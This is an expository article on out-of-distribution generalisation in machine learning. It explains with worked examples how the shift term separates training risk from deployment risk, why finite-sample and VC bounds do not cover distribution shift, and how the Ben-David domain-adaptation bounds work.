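# Out-of-distribution generalisation: how deployment risk exceeds training risk when the data distribution changes

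## Training risk, deployment risk and the term between them

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on cases drawn from a different distribution than its training data. A model learns from one set of examples, and people then use it in another hospital, in a later year, or on customers unlike those in the records. Textbook theory assumes that both sets of cases come from the same probability distribution. When they don't, as is often the case, the error rate users experience can be far from the one the developer measured. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gave the problem one of its names and illustrated it with a spam filter that takes a few years to build, during which the spam changes. The practical question is how much worse a model will do in use, and whether that amount can be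 bounded in advance.

A case consists of an input x, such as the text of an email, and a label y, the correct answer, such as "spam". A model f takes the input and returns a prediction f(x). The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad that prediction is. The examples below use a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The algebra works for other losses too.

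A distribution assigns probabilities to all possible pairs of input and label. The training distribution, P, is the one that the training examples come from; many papers call it the source. The deployment distribution, Q, is the one that the model meets in use, and papers also call it the target or test distribution. The risk of a model is its expected loss over a whole distribution:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]  and  R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

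Nobody observes either risk directly. A developer has a finite sample S of n labelled cases from P and can compute only the average loss on it, the empirical risk:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The learner picks f from a hypothesis class, which is the set of models available to it. The class might be all straight-line boundaries between two kinds of point, or every function that a given neural network can compute by varying its weights. The class matters because the learner uses the sample S to choose f, and a richer class contains more models that fit S partly by luck.

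### An exact identity

To connect what the developer can compute with what users will experience, start from deployment risk, then add and subtract the other two quantities:

R_Q(f) = R_S(f) + [R_P(f) − R_S(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

The first bracket is the error from using a sample to estimate risk under P. It usually shrinks as the sample grows, and finite-sample bounds control it by guaranteeing that empirical risk is close to risk on the distribution the sample came from. The last bracket, the shift term, is the change in risk from replacing P with Q, and the sample size n does not appear in it.

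R_S(f) and R_P(f) cancel on the right, so the identity is true by arithmetic. It holds for any model, without independent sampling or any resemblance between P and Q. Learning anything about deployment from it therefore requires an estimate or bound on the last bracket, which takes either an assumption or some data. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes the identity more briefly as R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f), where Δ(f) is the last bracket. Zhao argues that low training risk never implies low deployment risk unconditionally, because some relation has to hold between the environments a learner has seen and the one it will face.

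Holding out a test set drawn from P gives the developer a better estimate of R_P(f) but leaves the shift term unchanged. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses the same add-and-subtract step to compare models' errors on an old test set and a newly collected one. It includes an extra term, the "adaptivity gap", because researchers had tuned models against the old test set for years, which might have made its scores too optimistic. The paper's "distribution gap" is the shift term with its sign reversed.

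### A worked example

Suppose that every case belongs to group A or group B, and that the input shows which. The model errs on 2% of group A and 30% of group B. Group B is rare in the training distribution and common in deployment.

| | Share in training | Share in deployment | Error rate under the training rule | Error rate if B's rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
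| Group B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 50% |

Training risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If only the shares change, deployment risk is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%, so the shift term is 14 percentage points. If the error rate on the training sample is 4%, the full identity is 18.8 = 4.0 + 0.8 + 14.0. A finite-sample bound applies to the 0.8, which is the gap between the error rate on the training sample and training risk.

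Only the groups' shares changed here, not the model or its risk within either group. Poudel (2026) proves the general version in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*. In a world that alternates between a calm and a crisis regime, the shift term equals the change in the crisis share times the difference between the two regimes' risks. For groups A and B that is 0.5 × 28 points, or 14 points again. The term is therefore zero if the shares don't change or if the model does equally well in both groups.

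Because of that second condition, selecting models by training risk can favour the one with the higher deployment risk. A model g that errs on 10% of each group has a training risk of 10%, more than twice that of f, but its deployment risk is also 10%, against 18.8% for f. The shift term therefore depends on the model as well as the pair of distributions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) offers two ways of measuring a shift. One is the risk difference for a given classifier. The other is a divergence, a distance-like number computed from P and Q alone, which is therefore the same for f and g.

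The term can also be negative. If deployment consisted of 99% group A and 1% group B, risk would fall to about 2.3%, and the shift term would be −2.5 points. This happens with real data. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. For one version, they used the ten candidate images per class that paid annotators had most often picked as belonging to that class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on that version than on the original test images because the new images were easier. Sampling error for a test set of that size is about one point at most, and past tuning to the original images would have raised the original score instead.

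If group B's labels also start to follow a different rule, and the model's error rate there rises from 30% to 50%, deployment risk becomes 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 50% = 30.8%. The shift term grows to 26 percentage points, with 14 coming from the new group shares and 12 from the new rule.

### Splitting the shift term into an input part and a label part

The same bookkeeping works for any number of possible inputs. Write r_P(x) for the model's expected loss at input x when labels follow the training rule, and r_Q(x) for its expected loss there when labels follow the deployment rule. Then

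R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = {E_Q[r_P(x)] − E_P[r_P(x)]} + E_Q[r_Q(x) − r_P(x)]

The input part, in curly brackets, keeps the old error rates and changes only how often each input occurs. The label part is the remainder, which keeps the new input frequencies and changes the rule. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from this split and looks for subgroups where either part is large.

The split is useful because the two parts call for different repairs. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. If accuracy fell only because Maryland has more people of the kinds the model already found hard, refitting on reweighted West Virginia data may help. If the same kind of person has a different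 chance of being employed in Maryland, the repair requires Maryland labels or new variables that account for the difference.

The total is exact, but the sizes of its parts depend on the order of the changes. The formula above changes the frequencies first and the rule second. In the opposite order, the rule changes while group B is still only 10% of the population, which adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, and group B's rise to 60% then adds 0.5 × 48 = 24. Cai and colleagues avoid picking an order by comparing the two rules on a shared population, weighted towards inputs that are common in both distributions (in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p and q are an input's two frequencies). In the example, that population is about 76% group A and 24% group B.

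| How to split the 26 points | Input part | Label part |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies first, then the rule | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| The rule first, then frequencies | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Shared population of Cai and colleagues | 21.3 | 4.7 |

The disagreement arises because the two changes interact. A higher error rate in group B raises the overall error more when group B is larger, and that extra increase cannot be attributed to either change alone. Economists have known this problem for decades from the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which divides the gap between two groups' average outcomes, such as wages, in the same way. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether switching the reference group can reverse a conclusion. In one set of intensive-care patients, men's mortality was 3.5 points higher than women's. Differences in the patients'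 measurements on admission accounted for +2.1 points of that gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 with men, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, switching the reference changed the sign of one part or the other in 27 with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables. A statement such as "most of the drop is covariate shift" therefore means little unless it specifies the order of the changes or the reference population. The figures of 14 and 12 points assume that frequencies change first.

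A worse difficulty arises when deployment contains inputs that never occur in training. The input part depends on r_P(x), the loss at x under the training rule, which is undefined for these inputs because they have no training rule. Suppose a new group C makes up 10% of deployment and none of training, with A at 40%, B at 50% and B's rule unchanged. If the model errs on 45% of group C, deployment risk is 20.3% and the shift term is 15.5 points, and both are well defined. The split between input and label is not, because it depends on what we assume about C under the training rule. If we assume the model would have made no errors on C, the input part is 11 points and the label part is 4.5. If we assume it would always have been wrong, they are 21 and −5.5. Nothing about P determines which assumption is right. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows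 that the usual measure of a changed rule is arbitrary here for the same reason, and that samples therefore cannot estimate it.

Two approaches avoid this problem, each by replacing the original quantity with a different one. Cai and colleagues use a shared population that excludes group C, so they compare the rules only where both exist and count the loss on unfamiliar inputs as a separate input term. Chen and Xia match deployment inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the labels within each pair. Their error bound therefore requires that the model's output and the loss not change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Group B does not pose this problem because it occurs in training. It is six times as frequent in deployment, and this ratio, called the density ratio, appears in some of the bounds on the shift term.

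### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts by what stays fixed, since the fixed part is what a learner can carry over from training.

| Type | What stays fixed | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The rule linking input to label | How often each input occurs | A smoking ban changes people's habits, but the cancer risk that goes with a given habit stays the same |
| Label shift | What the cases with each label look like | How often each label occurs | A disease spreads, with the same symptoms as before |
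| Concept shift | Nothing in particular | The rule linking input to label | Treatment improves, and patients with the same test results now survive |
| Subpopulation shift | The distribution of cases within each group | The groups' shares | Group B grows from 10% to 60% |

These names are not fully settled. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, listed six other names for the general problem and found contradictory definitions of covariate shift. They call label shift "prior probability shift" and use "concept shift" only where the input frequencies stay fixed. They set aside the case in which the frequencies and the rule both change, because they considered it rarer and too hard to solve at the time. Cai and colleagues instead assume that real shifts combine the two. The second version of the worked example is such a combination,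 and it is intractable only without labels from deployment.

The smoking example comes from Amos Storkey's opening chapter in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' collection. Storkey points out that other people's habits don't affect one person's risk, so a model that has learned the right rule needs no correction when habits change. Covariate shift can still raise the error rate because, in practice, a model only approximates the rule. A straight line fitted to a curve can be accurate over one stretch of inputs and very inaccurate over another, and the deployment inputs may fall in the second stretch. Even a perfect model has a higher risk if deployment contains more of the inputs whose outcomes are hard to predict.

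Label shift usually produces both an input part and a label part. Suppose that 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. If the share of the population that is ill rises from 10% to 50%, the share of people with a cough who are ill rises from 47% to 89%. The disease's symptoms haven't changed, but coughs are more common (the input part) and a person with a cough is more likely to be ill (the label part). Someone who knows that label shift is the cause can correct the rule for predicting illness from a cough with a single number, the new rate of illness, but without that knowledge they would have to learn the rule again.

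Subpopulation shift is covariate shift when the input reveals the group, as in the worked example, but it can look like concept shift when the groups are hidden. Suppose an input is equally common in both groups and has a positive label 10% of the time in A and 70% of the time in B. That input is then positive 16% of the time over the training mix and 46% over the deployment mix. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) simulated four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data, and tested TabPFN on equal numbers from each. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups and was about 31% in the worst one. Real datasets can be more unbalanced. In Waterbirds, one of the twelve datasets that *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assembled, the largest group supplies 73% of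 the training images and the smallest 1.2%. *Change is Hard* also counts it as subpopulation shift when a group is missing from training altogether, which raises the same problem as group C.

### What the learner knows about deployment

How much we can say about the shift term depends on what we have besides the training sample. Without deployment data, we can only make an assumption about the possible changes. If we assume subpopulation shift between A and B, deployment risk is an average of 2% and 30% with unknown weights, so it cannot exceed 30%. This is why Yang and colleagues can treat the worst possible mix and the worst single group as the same objective. The bound holds only if the assumption does, and once B's rule changes, deployment risk is 30.8%.

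The mix of regimes is hard to estimate in advance. Poudel tested the two-regime formula on 25 years of share-index data. The penalty tracked the real gaps between training and deployment well (a rank correlation of 0.73) when it was calculated afterwards from the actual proportion of crisis periods. Estimates made from the training period alone showed no significant correlation with those gaps.

In domain generalisation, a learner has training data from several environments, such as ten hospitals, but none from the eleventh, where the model will be deployed. If the model's error rate in group B is near 30% at all ten hospitals, that is some evidence that it will be near 30% at the eleventh. This evidence is strongest when the ten hospitals differ from one another in the ways the eleventh might differ from them. Zhao notes that if a misleading pattern is equally strong in every training environment,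 the learner cannot tell from the training data that the pattern is unstable.

In domain adaptation the learner has some data from deployment, typically inputs without labels. These are enough to estimate each group's share. If 40% of the inputs are from A and 60% from B, weighting the groups' training error rates by those shares gives an overall error rate of 18.8%, which is correct if the rule has stayed the same. If the rule has changed, the unlabelled inputs look the same and the estimate is 12 percentage points too low.

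A small number of deployment labels can show that more than the mix has changed. With 100 randomly chosen labelled cases from Maryland, a team can estimate a true error rate of 30.8% to within about 9 points either way, which is usually enough to rule out the 18.8% expected if only the mix had changed. In most applications, 100 cases are far too few to train a replacement model. Cai and colleagues designed their method for this situation.

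## Why finite-sample guarantees do not cover the shift term

The simplest bound on the gap between empirical risk and training risk (0.8 points in the worked example) has a two-step proof, and only the first depends on where the data come from.

### The bound for a finite class

Take a single model f, chosen before anyone has looked at the data. If the n cases in the sample are independent draws from P, the model's losses on them behave like n tosses of a biased coin that shows 1 with probability R_P(f). The empirical risk R_S(f) is the fraction of tosses that show 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that this fraction is far from the true probability:

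Pr[ |R_S(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

A learner, however, chooses its model after seeing the sample, and a poor model can look good by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition on the strength of one trial shot each. With enough poor archers in the line-up, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and go to the competition in place of a good one. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every model in the class at once. The second step gets there with the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. For a class of |H| models,

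Pr[ some f in the class has |R_S(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

|R_S(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n )

Hoeffding's inequality is the step that depends on the training distribution. It bounds the probability that the average loss on the training cases is far from its expected value, which is R_P(f) because the cases come from P. We could replace R_P(f) with R_Q(f) only if the cases came from Q or the two risks were equal. The union bound only adds up probabilities, so it doesn't change which risk the guarantee covers.

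Suppose the class has a million models and we want 95% confidence. With 100,000 examples, the bound on the gap is about 0.9 percentage points. A developer who sees an error rate of 4.0% on the sample can then be confident that training risk is below about 4.9%, and in the worked example it is indeed 4.8%. With 10 million examples the bound shrinks to about 0.09 points. The shift term of that model is 14 points in both cases. All the extra data can do is make it more certain that the empirical risk is about 14 points away from the risk that users experience. (With more data the learner might choose a different model, whose shift term might be larger or smaller. The bound gives no information about which.)

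For one model fixed in advance, 100,000 examples give a bound of 0.43 points. Choosing among a million models about doubles the bound, which depends on the number of models only through its logarithm.

### Infinite classes and other kinds of bound

A plane contains infinitely many straight lines, so the formula above is useless for a class of straight-line boundaries. VC theory, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead counts the ways a class can label a finite set of points. The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and for lines in a plane it is 3. On a larger set of N points, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eN/d)^d different labellings. For lines and 200,000 points, this limit is about 6 × 10¹⁵, out of 2^200,000 possible labellings. The logarithm of 6 × 10¹⁵ is about 36, compared with 14 for a million,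 so the infinite class behaves much like a finite one.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth turned this idea into a famous sample bound in 1989. The version in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) assumes that some rule in the class labels every input correctly. If the number of examples satisfies

n ≥ (C × d / ε) × log(1/(δε))

for a certain constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class that makes no mistakes on the sample has a risk of at most ε. Once again, this is risk on the distribution that supplied the sample.

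Later researchers studied how many examples are necessary. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits Steve Hanneke with removing the last unnecessary log(1/ε) factor in 2016, by allowing learners to output hypotheses outside the class. Such improvements reduce n, the number of examples required, but do not address a change in the distribution.

The proof for infinite classes relies on P in a second way. In Zhao's version, the proof replaces the unknown risk with the error rate on an imaginary second sample, pairs each real case with an imaginary one, and swaps the members of each pair at random. The swaps change nothing on average because both members come from P. If the second sample came from Q, the swaps would change the result and the proof would fail.

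Three newer families of bound replace the size of the class with something more closely tied to the model that the learner actually chose:

- PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far the learner moved from a preference among models that it fixed before seeing the data.
- Margin bounds depend on the size of a network's weights and on how clearly its outputs fall on one side of the decision boundary.
- Stability bounds depend on how much the loss changes when a fresh case replaces one training example.

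All three can be much smaller than a VC bound, and all three limit the gap between empirical risk and risk on the same distribution. The reason is easiest to see for stability, where Zhao proves that the expected gap equals the average loss on a new case when the model trained without it, minus the average loss on that case when it replaced an old one in the training data. The proof swaps the new case with the old one, which is valid only if both come from P.

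A bound based on a held-out test set doesn't have to account for the search over models, because the developer has already fixed the model, so it needs only the first step of the proof. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends, but warns that benchmark results transfer badly to the real world for many reasons. With 100,000 test cases, the 0.43-point bound above applies, but it covers R_Q(f) only if those cases come from Q.

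### The red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which the finite-sample guarantee is as good as it could be, but the shift term can still reach its maximum. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, and in every training photograph the top-left pixel happens to be red. Later it receives photographs where that pixel is yellow.

Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One is the rule we wanted, which ignores the pixel. The other, "cat XOR pixel colour" (XOR means "exclusive or"), gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow.

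| Photograph | Rule that ignores the pixel | XOR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | Dog | Cat |

Both rules have zero empirical risk and zero training risk. If every deployment photograph has a yellow pixel, the first rule's deployment risk is zero and the XOR rule's is 100%. If 30% of the photographs have one, the XOR rule's shift term is 30 percentage points.

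More training data cannot separate the XOR rule from the correct rule. When the correct rule is in the class, the usual argument is that a bad rule will probably make a mistake on a large enough sample. A model with error rate ε on the training distribution makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). With a million models and 100,000 examples, there is at most a 5% chance that any model with a training risk above 0.017% makes no mistakes on the sample. This argument does not rule out the XOR rule, because its training risk is zero. All of its mistakes lie on inputs that have zero probability under P, so with probability 1 it makes no mistakes on a training sample of any size.

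The example is otherwise mild. The pixel's colour doesn't change whether the image shows a cat, so this is pure covariate shift, and the hypothesis class contains a rule that is perfect on both distributions. The difficulty, as with group C, is that the new inputs never occur in training. Impossibility theorems extend this difficulty to much broader settings.

A learner may still generalise well without a guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues chose the example because nobody seriously expects a practical image classifier to fail on it. They conclude that the outcome depends on which of the equally good rules the learner prefers by default, as well as on the training distribution, the deployment distribution, the sample and the class of rules.

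A preference for simple rules can exclude the XOR rule only once we have said which features are basic, because simplicity depends on that choice. Aaronson and colleagues trace this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 considered the predicate "grue". In their version, it means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, so every emerald observed so far is as much grue as green. "Grue" looks contrived to us, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, then green) would need a date to define "green". Similarly, an engineer could parameterise a network so that the XOR rule was the simple one. Aaronson and colleagues supply an assumption about which features are basic, under which rules that use few features transfer to new distributions.

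### Two separate complaints

Aaronson and colleagues distinguish two problems that people often conflate when they object that classical bounds explain little about modern neural networks. First, the networks have far too many parameters, and the samples are far too small, for the standard theorems to explain how well the networks do even on the training distribution. Second, the theorems assume that training and test data come from the same distribution.

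The first complaint is that the bound is loose. A network with 4 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, belongs to a finite class of 2^64,000,000,000 models. With 456,285 training examples, the formula for a finite class gives a gap of about 22,000 percentage points, although an error rate can only lie between 0 and 100%. Counting labellings instead of models still leaves the bound too loose. Zhao shows that for one simple type of network with p parameters the VC dimension is at most of order p log p, and notes that the resulting bound becomes useful only when there are about as many examples as parameters. We also can't assume that training avoids the strange models in such a large class, because deep networks can fit random labels on real images almost perfectly.

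Researchers have made progress in tightening these bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by counting the roughly 24,000 internal features the model uses instead of its parameters. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound is 14.8 bits, which is still twice the measured loss of 7.4 bits and only slightly below the 15.6 bits for random guessing. With 32,000 samples, the bound rises to 20.1 bits and is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from random guessing. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tightens stability bounds and applies them to a hate speech classifier built on a language model.

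The second complaint is separate, because a bound's tightness does not depend on whether it concerns the right distribution. The XOR rule, for example, satisfies a tight bound of 0.017% that concerns the wrong distribution. More training data, smaller models and better proofs can tighten a bound, but they do not remove the mismatch between distributions.

### A tight bound for a language model

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gives a bound that largely resolves the first complaint for a model of realistic size. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforces the answers that pass. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating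 questions into SQL, a database query language. Each domain had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million problems.

The proof again uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, with two changes. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as an additional input. They also divide the failure probability δ unequally among the models. The simple proof gives each of the |H| models an equal share, but here a model's share is roughly proportional to 2^−b, where b is the number of bits needed to describe how it differs from the original model. The penalty then depends on b instead of |H|.

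To make the description short, the researchers trained a "teacher" with an ordinary fine-tuning method, then trained a "student" to imitate it. The student could differ from the original model in only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For mathematics, all the changes fit into 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. The teacher's size does not affect the bound, because only the description of the final student is counted. The students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

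For mathematics, the formula gives a penalty of about 11 points at 95% confidence, compared with the 22,000 points from counting every parameter. About 8 of those 11 points come from the limited number of training problems. Most of the rest is there because Zhu and colleagues estimated the student's accuracy on 4,096 of the problems instead of all of them. Across the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The guarantee therefore shows that the student learned something that carries over to unseen problems from the training distribution.

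Zhu and colleagues state that the guarantee fails if deployment problems come from a different distribution. They prove an extension to a new distribution of prompts, but it requires a sample of those prompts and a checker that can score the model's answers to them. The developer must also have chosen the model without using that sample, so the length of the description no longer matters. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the penalty is only about 2.4 points. This is the test-set bound with test cases from Q, so deployment risk is measured directly rather than inferred from the training data.

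Each of the four students was scored on the other three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics did best, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model. The student trained on SQL did worst, with a guarantee on mathematics 4.0 points below the original model, although part of that shortfall is the penalty itself. Yet the SQL student had the tightest guarantee of the four on its own training distribution, with a penalty of only about 6 points, because it had 2.5 million training problems.

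## Bounds based on how well a model class can tell the two distributions apart

Zhu and colleagues needed scored answers from a new distribution of prompts to extend their guarantee to it. Developers often have only unlabelled inputs from deployment, and a family of theorems from the 2000s bounds the shift term in that case. These theorems add to training risk a distance between the two input distributions, which a developer can estimate without labels, and an allowance for the labels, which a developer usually has to assume is small.

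### The total-variation bound

The simplest distance compares the probabilities of sets of inputs. Any set, such as group B, has one probability under P and another under Q, and the total variation distance is the largest difference between the two that any set gives. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use twice this distance, written d₁(P, Q). Their Theorem 1 holds for every model f:

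R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d₁(P, Q) + min{ E_P|y_P(x) − y_Q(x)|, E_Q|y_P(x) − y_Q(x)| }

Here y_P(x) and y_Q(x) are the correct labels (0 or 1) for x under the training and deployment labelling rules. The last term is the share of inputs to which the two rules give different labels, measured under whichever distribution makes that share smaller.

In the worked example without a rule change, the last term is zero. The set whose probability changes most is group B, which goes from 10% in training to 60% in deployment, so d₁ is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The bound on the error rate is therefore 0.048 + 1.0, or 104.8%, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

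The doubling is unnecessary. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than the total variation distance, so a shift term of 0.5 is enough and the bound falls to 54.8%. That is still almost three times the true deployment risk of 18.8%. Risk would rise by the full 50 points for a model that is always right on group A and always wrong on group B. Total variation depends only on P and Q, so the bound must cover that model even when the developer is using a much better one.

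If a fifth of group B's labels also flip, the last term is 2 points when measured under P and 12 points when measured under Q. These match the earlier sizes of the label part, which was 2 points when the rule changed before the frequencies and 12 when it changed after them. The proof works in either order, so the theorem can use the smaller value, 2 points.

Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons for replacing d₁. First, it is too strict because it considers every possible set of inputs, including sets unrelated to the errors of any model in use. Second, it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, no two photographs are identical, so the set of exactly the images in the training sample contains all of that sample and none of the deployment sample. The two samples therefore look as far apart as possible, even if P and Q are the same.

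### Counting only disagreements within the class

Both problems ease if we look at fewer sets. The sets that matter are those on which f could be wrong, or in other words those on which f disagrees with the correct rule. Nobody knows the correct rule, so Ben-David and colleagues let other models in the hypothesis class H stand in for it. They consider only the sets on which some two models in H disagree. The largest difference in probability over those sets is the discrepancy:

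disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of | Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

Twice this quantity is the HΔH-divergence, where HΔH stands for the collection of disagreement sets. The bound also needs the joint error λ. Let h\* be the model in H with the smallest sum of training and deployment risk, and let λ = R_P(h\*) + R_Q(h\*). Leaving aside sampling error, Theorem 2 is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + disc(P, Q) + λ

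The proof goes from f to the correct answers by way of h\*:

1. If f is wrong on a case, then either h\* is wrong on it too or the two models disagree. So R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h\*) + Pr_Q[f ≠ h\*].
2. No pair of models in H disagrees more often under Q than under P by more than the discrepancy. So Pr_Q[f ≠ h\*] ≤ Pr_P[f ≠ h\*] + disc(P, Q).
3. If f and h\* disagree on a case, at least one of them is wrong. So Pr_P[f ≠ h\*] ≤ R_P(f) + R_P(h\*).

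Substituting the third line into the second and the second into the first gives the theorem, where λ = R_P(h\*) + R_Q(h\*). The proof does not assume that the labelling rule stays the same. If the rule changes on inputs that both distributions contain, no single model can match both versions, and λ rises.

Suppose the best joint model errs on 2% of group A and 10% of group B. Its training risk is 2.8% and its deployment risk is 6.8%, so λ is 9.6 points. If two models disagree on a fraction a of group A and a fraction b of group B, their overall disagreement rate changes by 0.5 × |b − a| between training and deployment, because 50% of the probability moves from A to B. The discrepancy is the largest such change over all pairs in the class. If some pair disagrees on all of B and none of A, the discrepancy is 50 points and the bound is 4.8 + 50 + 9.6 = 64.4%. If a and b never differ by more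 than 40 points, the discrepancy is at most 20 points and the bound is at most 34.4%. The theorem improves on total variation only when the model class limits how much a pair's disagreement rate can differ between the groups.

A richer class tends to lower λ and raise the discrepancy. A class that contains only "always yes" and "always no" has a discrepancy of zero for any P and Q, because its two models disagree on every input, but its λ is large for most problems. The class of all functions has a λ of zero whenever each input has one correct label that is the same under P and Q, but its discrepancy is the total variation distance between P and Q.

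Ben-David and colleagues say that h\* embodies their notion of adaptability. If even the best joint model does badly, we cannot expect training on P to produce a good model for Q. Estimating λ requires labelled deployment data, and they point out that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a model trained elsewhere. In their application to product reviews, they assume that λ is negligible, reasoning that a classifier that gives weight to positive and negative words should work for every kind of product.

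### When only an irrelevant feature has changed

The theorem covers all models in the class at once, so it uses the same discrepancy for the best model as for the worst. In the red-pixel example, the correct rule and the XOR rule always agree in training, but they never agree in deployment if every deployment photograph has a yellow pixel. The discrepancy is then 1, its maximum, although λ is 0. The resulting bound of 100% equals the XOR rule's deployment error, but the correct rule's deployment error is 0%.

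A less contrived example than XOR uses one model that always answers "cat" and another that answers "cat" only when the pixel is red. These models also agree on every training photograph and disagree on every deployment photograph. Any class that contains both therefore has the maximal discrepancy, even though only the pixel's colour changed and that colour is irrelevant to the task.

The same example shows an advantage of the discrepancy over distances that ignore the model class. If no model in H uses the pixel, changing its colour does not add to the discrepancy, even though the training and deployment photographs have no image in common. Measures based on the density ratio can be infinite in that case, and Ben-David and colleagues point this out for one such measure, the Rényi divergence.

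### Estimating the distance by training a classifier

A developer can estimate a closely related distance with ordinary machine-learning tools. Label every training input 0 and every deployment input 1, take equal numbers of each, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier in H has error rate e on this task, then the estimated distance is

d_H = 2 × (1 − 2e)

An error rate of 50% means the class cannot separate the two sets at all, and the distance is 0. An error rate of 0 gives the maximum distance of 2. In the worked example, the best guess is "training" for group A and "deployment" for group B. This guess is wrong on 10% of the training inputs and 40% of the deployment inputs, or 25% on average, which gives a distance of 1.0, the same as d₁.

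This procedure does not give a valid upper bound on deployment risk, because it can underestimate the distance between the two distributions in two ways. First, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners train one with a smoother loss. If its error rate is higher than the best possible, the distance estimate is too low. Second, the procedure measures distance over sets that one model labels positive, whereas the theorem needs the distance over sets on which two models disagree, which can be larger.

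Sampling error is a further obstacle. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d, Theorem 2 adds the term

4 × √( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

For a VC dimension of 1,000, a million inputs from each side and 95% confidence, this term comes to 0.68, or 68 percentage points. Half of it would be enough, since the bound uses half the divergence. Reducing the term as printed to 5 points takes about 260 million inputs from each side. For a class of realistic size, the term can exceed everything else in the bound.

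### Two experiments on text

An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), shows how the terms behave on real data. It studies part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word with its grammatical function. The training data were 100 labelled sentences (about 2,500 words) of financial news from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the deployment data were abstracts of biomedical articles. The researchers estimated the distance using 500,000 unlabelled words from each source.

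They compared three representations, or ways of turning a word and its context into numbers for a linear classifier. The first kept the original 3 million yes-or-no features. The second compressed these to 200 numbers at random. The third, structural correspondence learning, also produced 200 numbers, but based them on how often each feature occurs together with "pivot" features that are common in both kinds of text. A financial-news feature and a biomedical feature with similar grammatical roles then get similar numbers.

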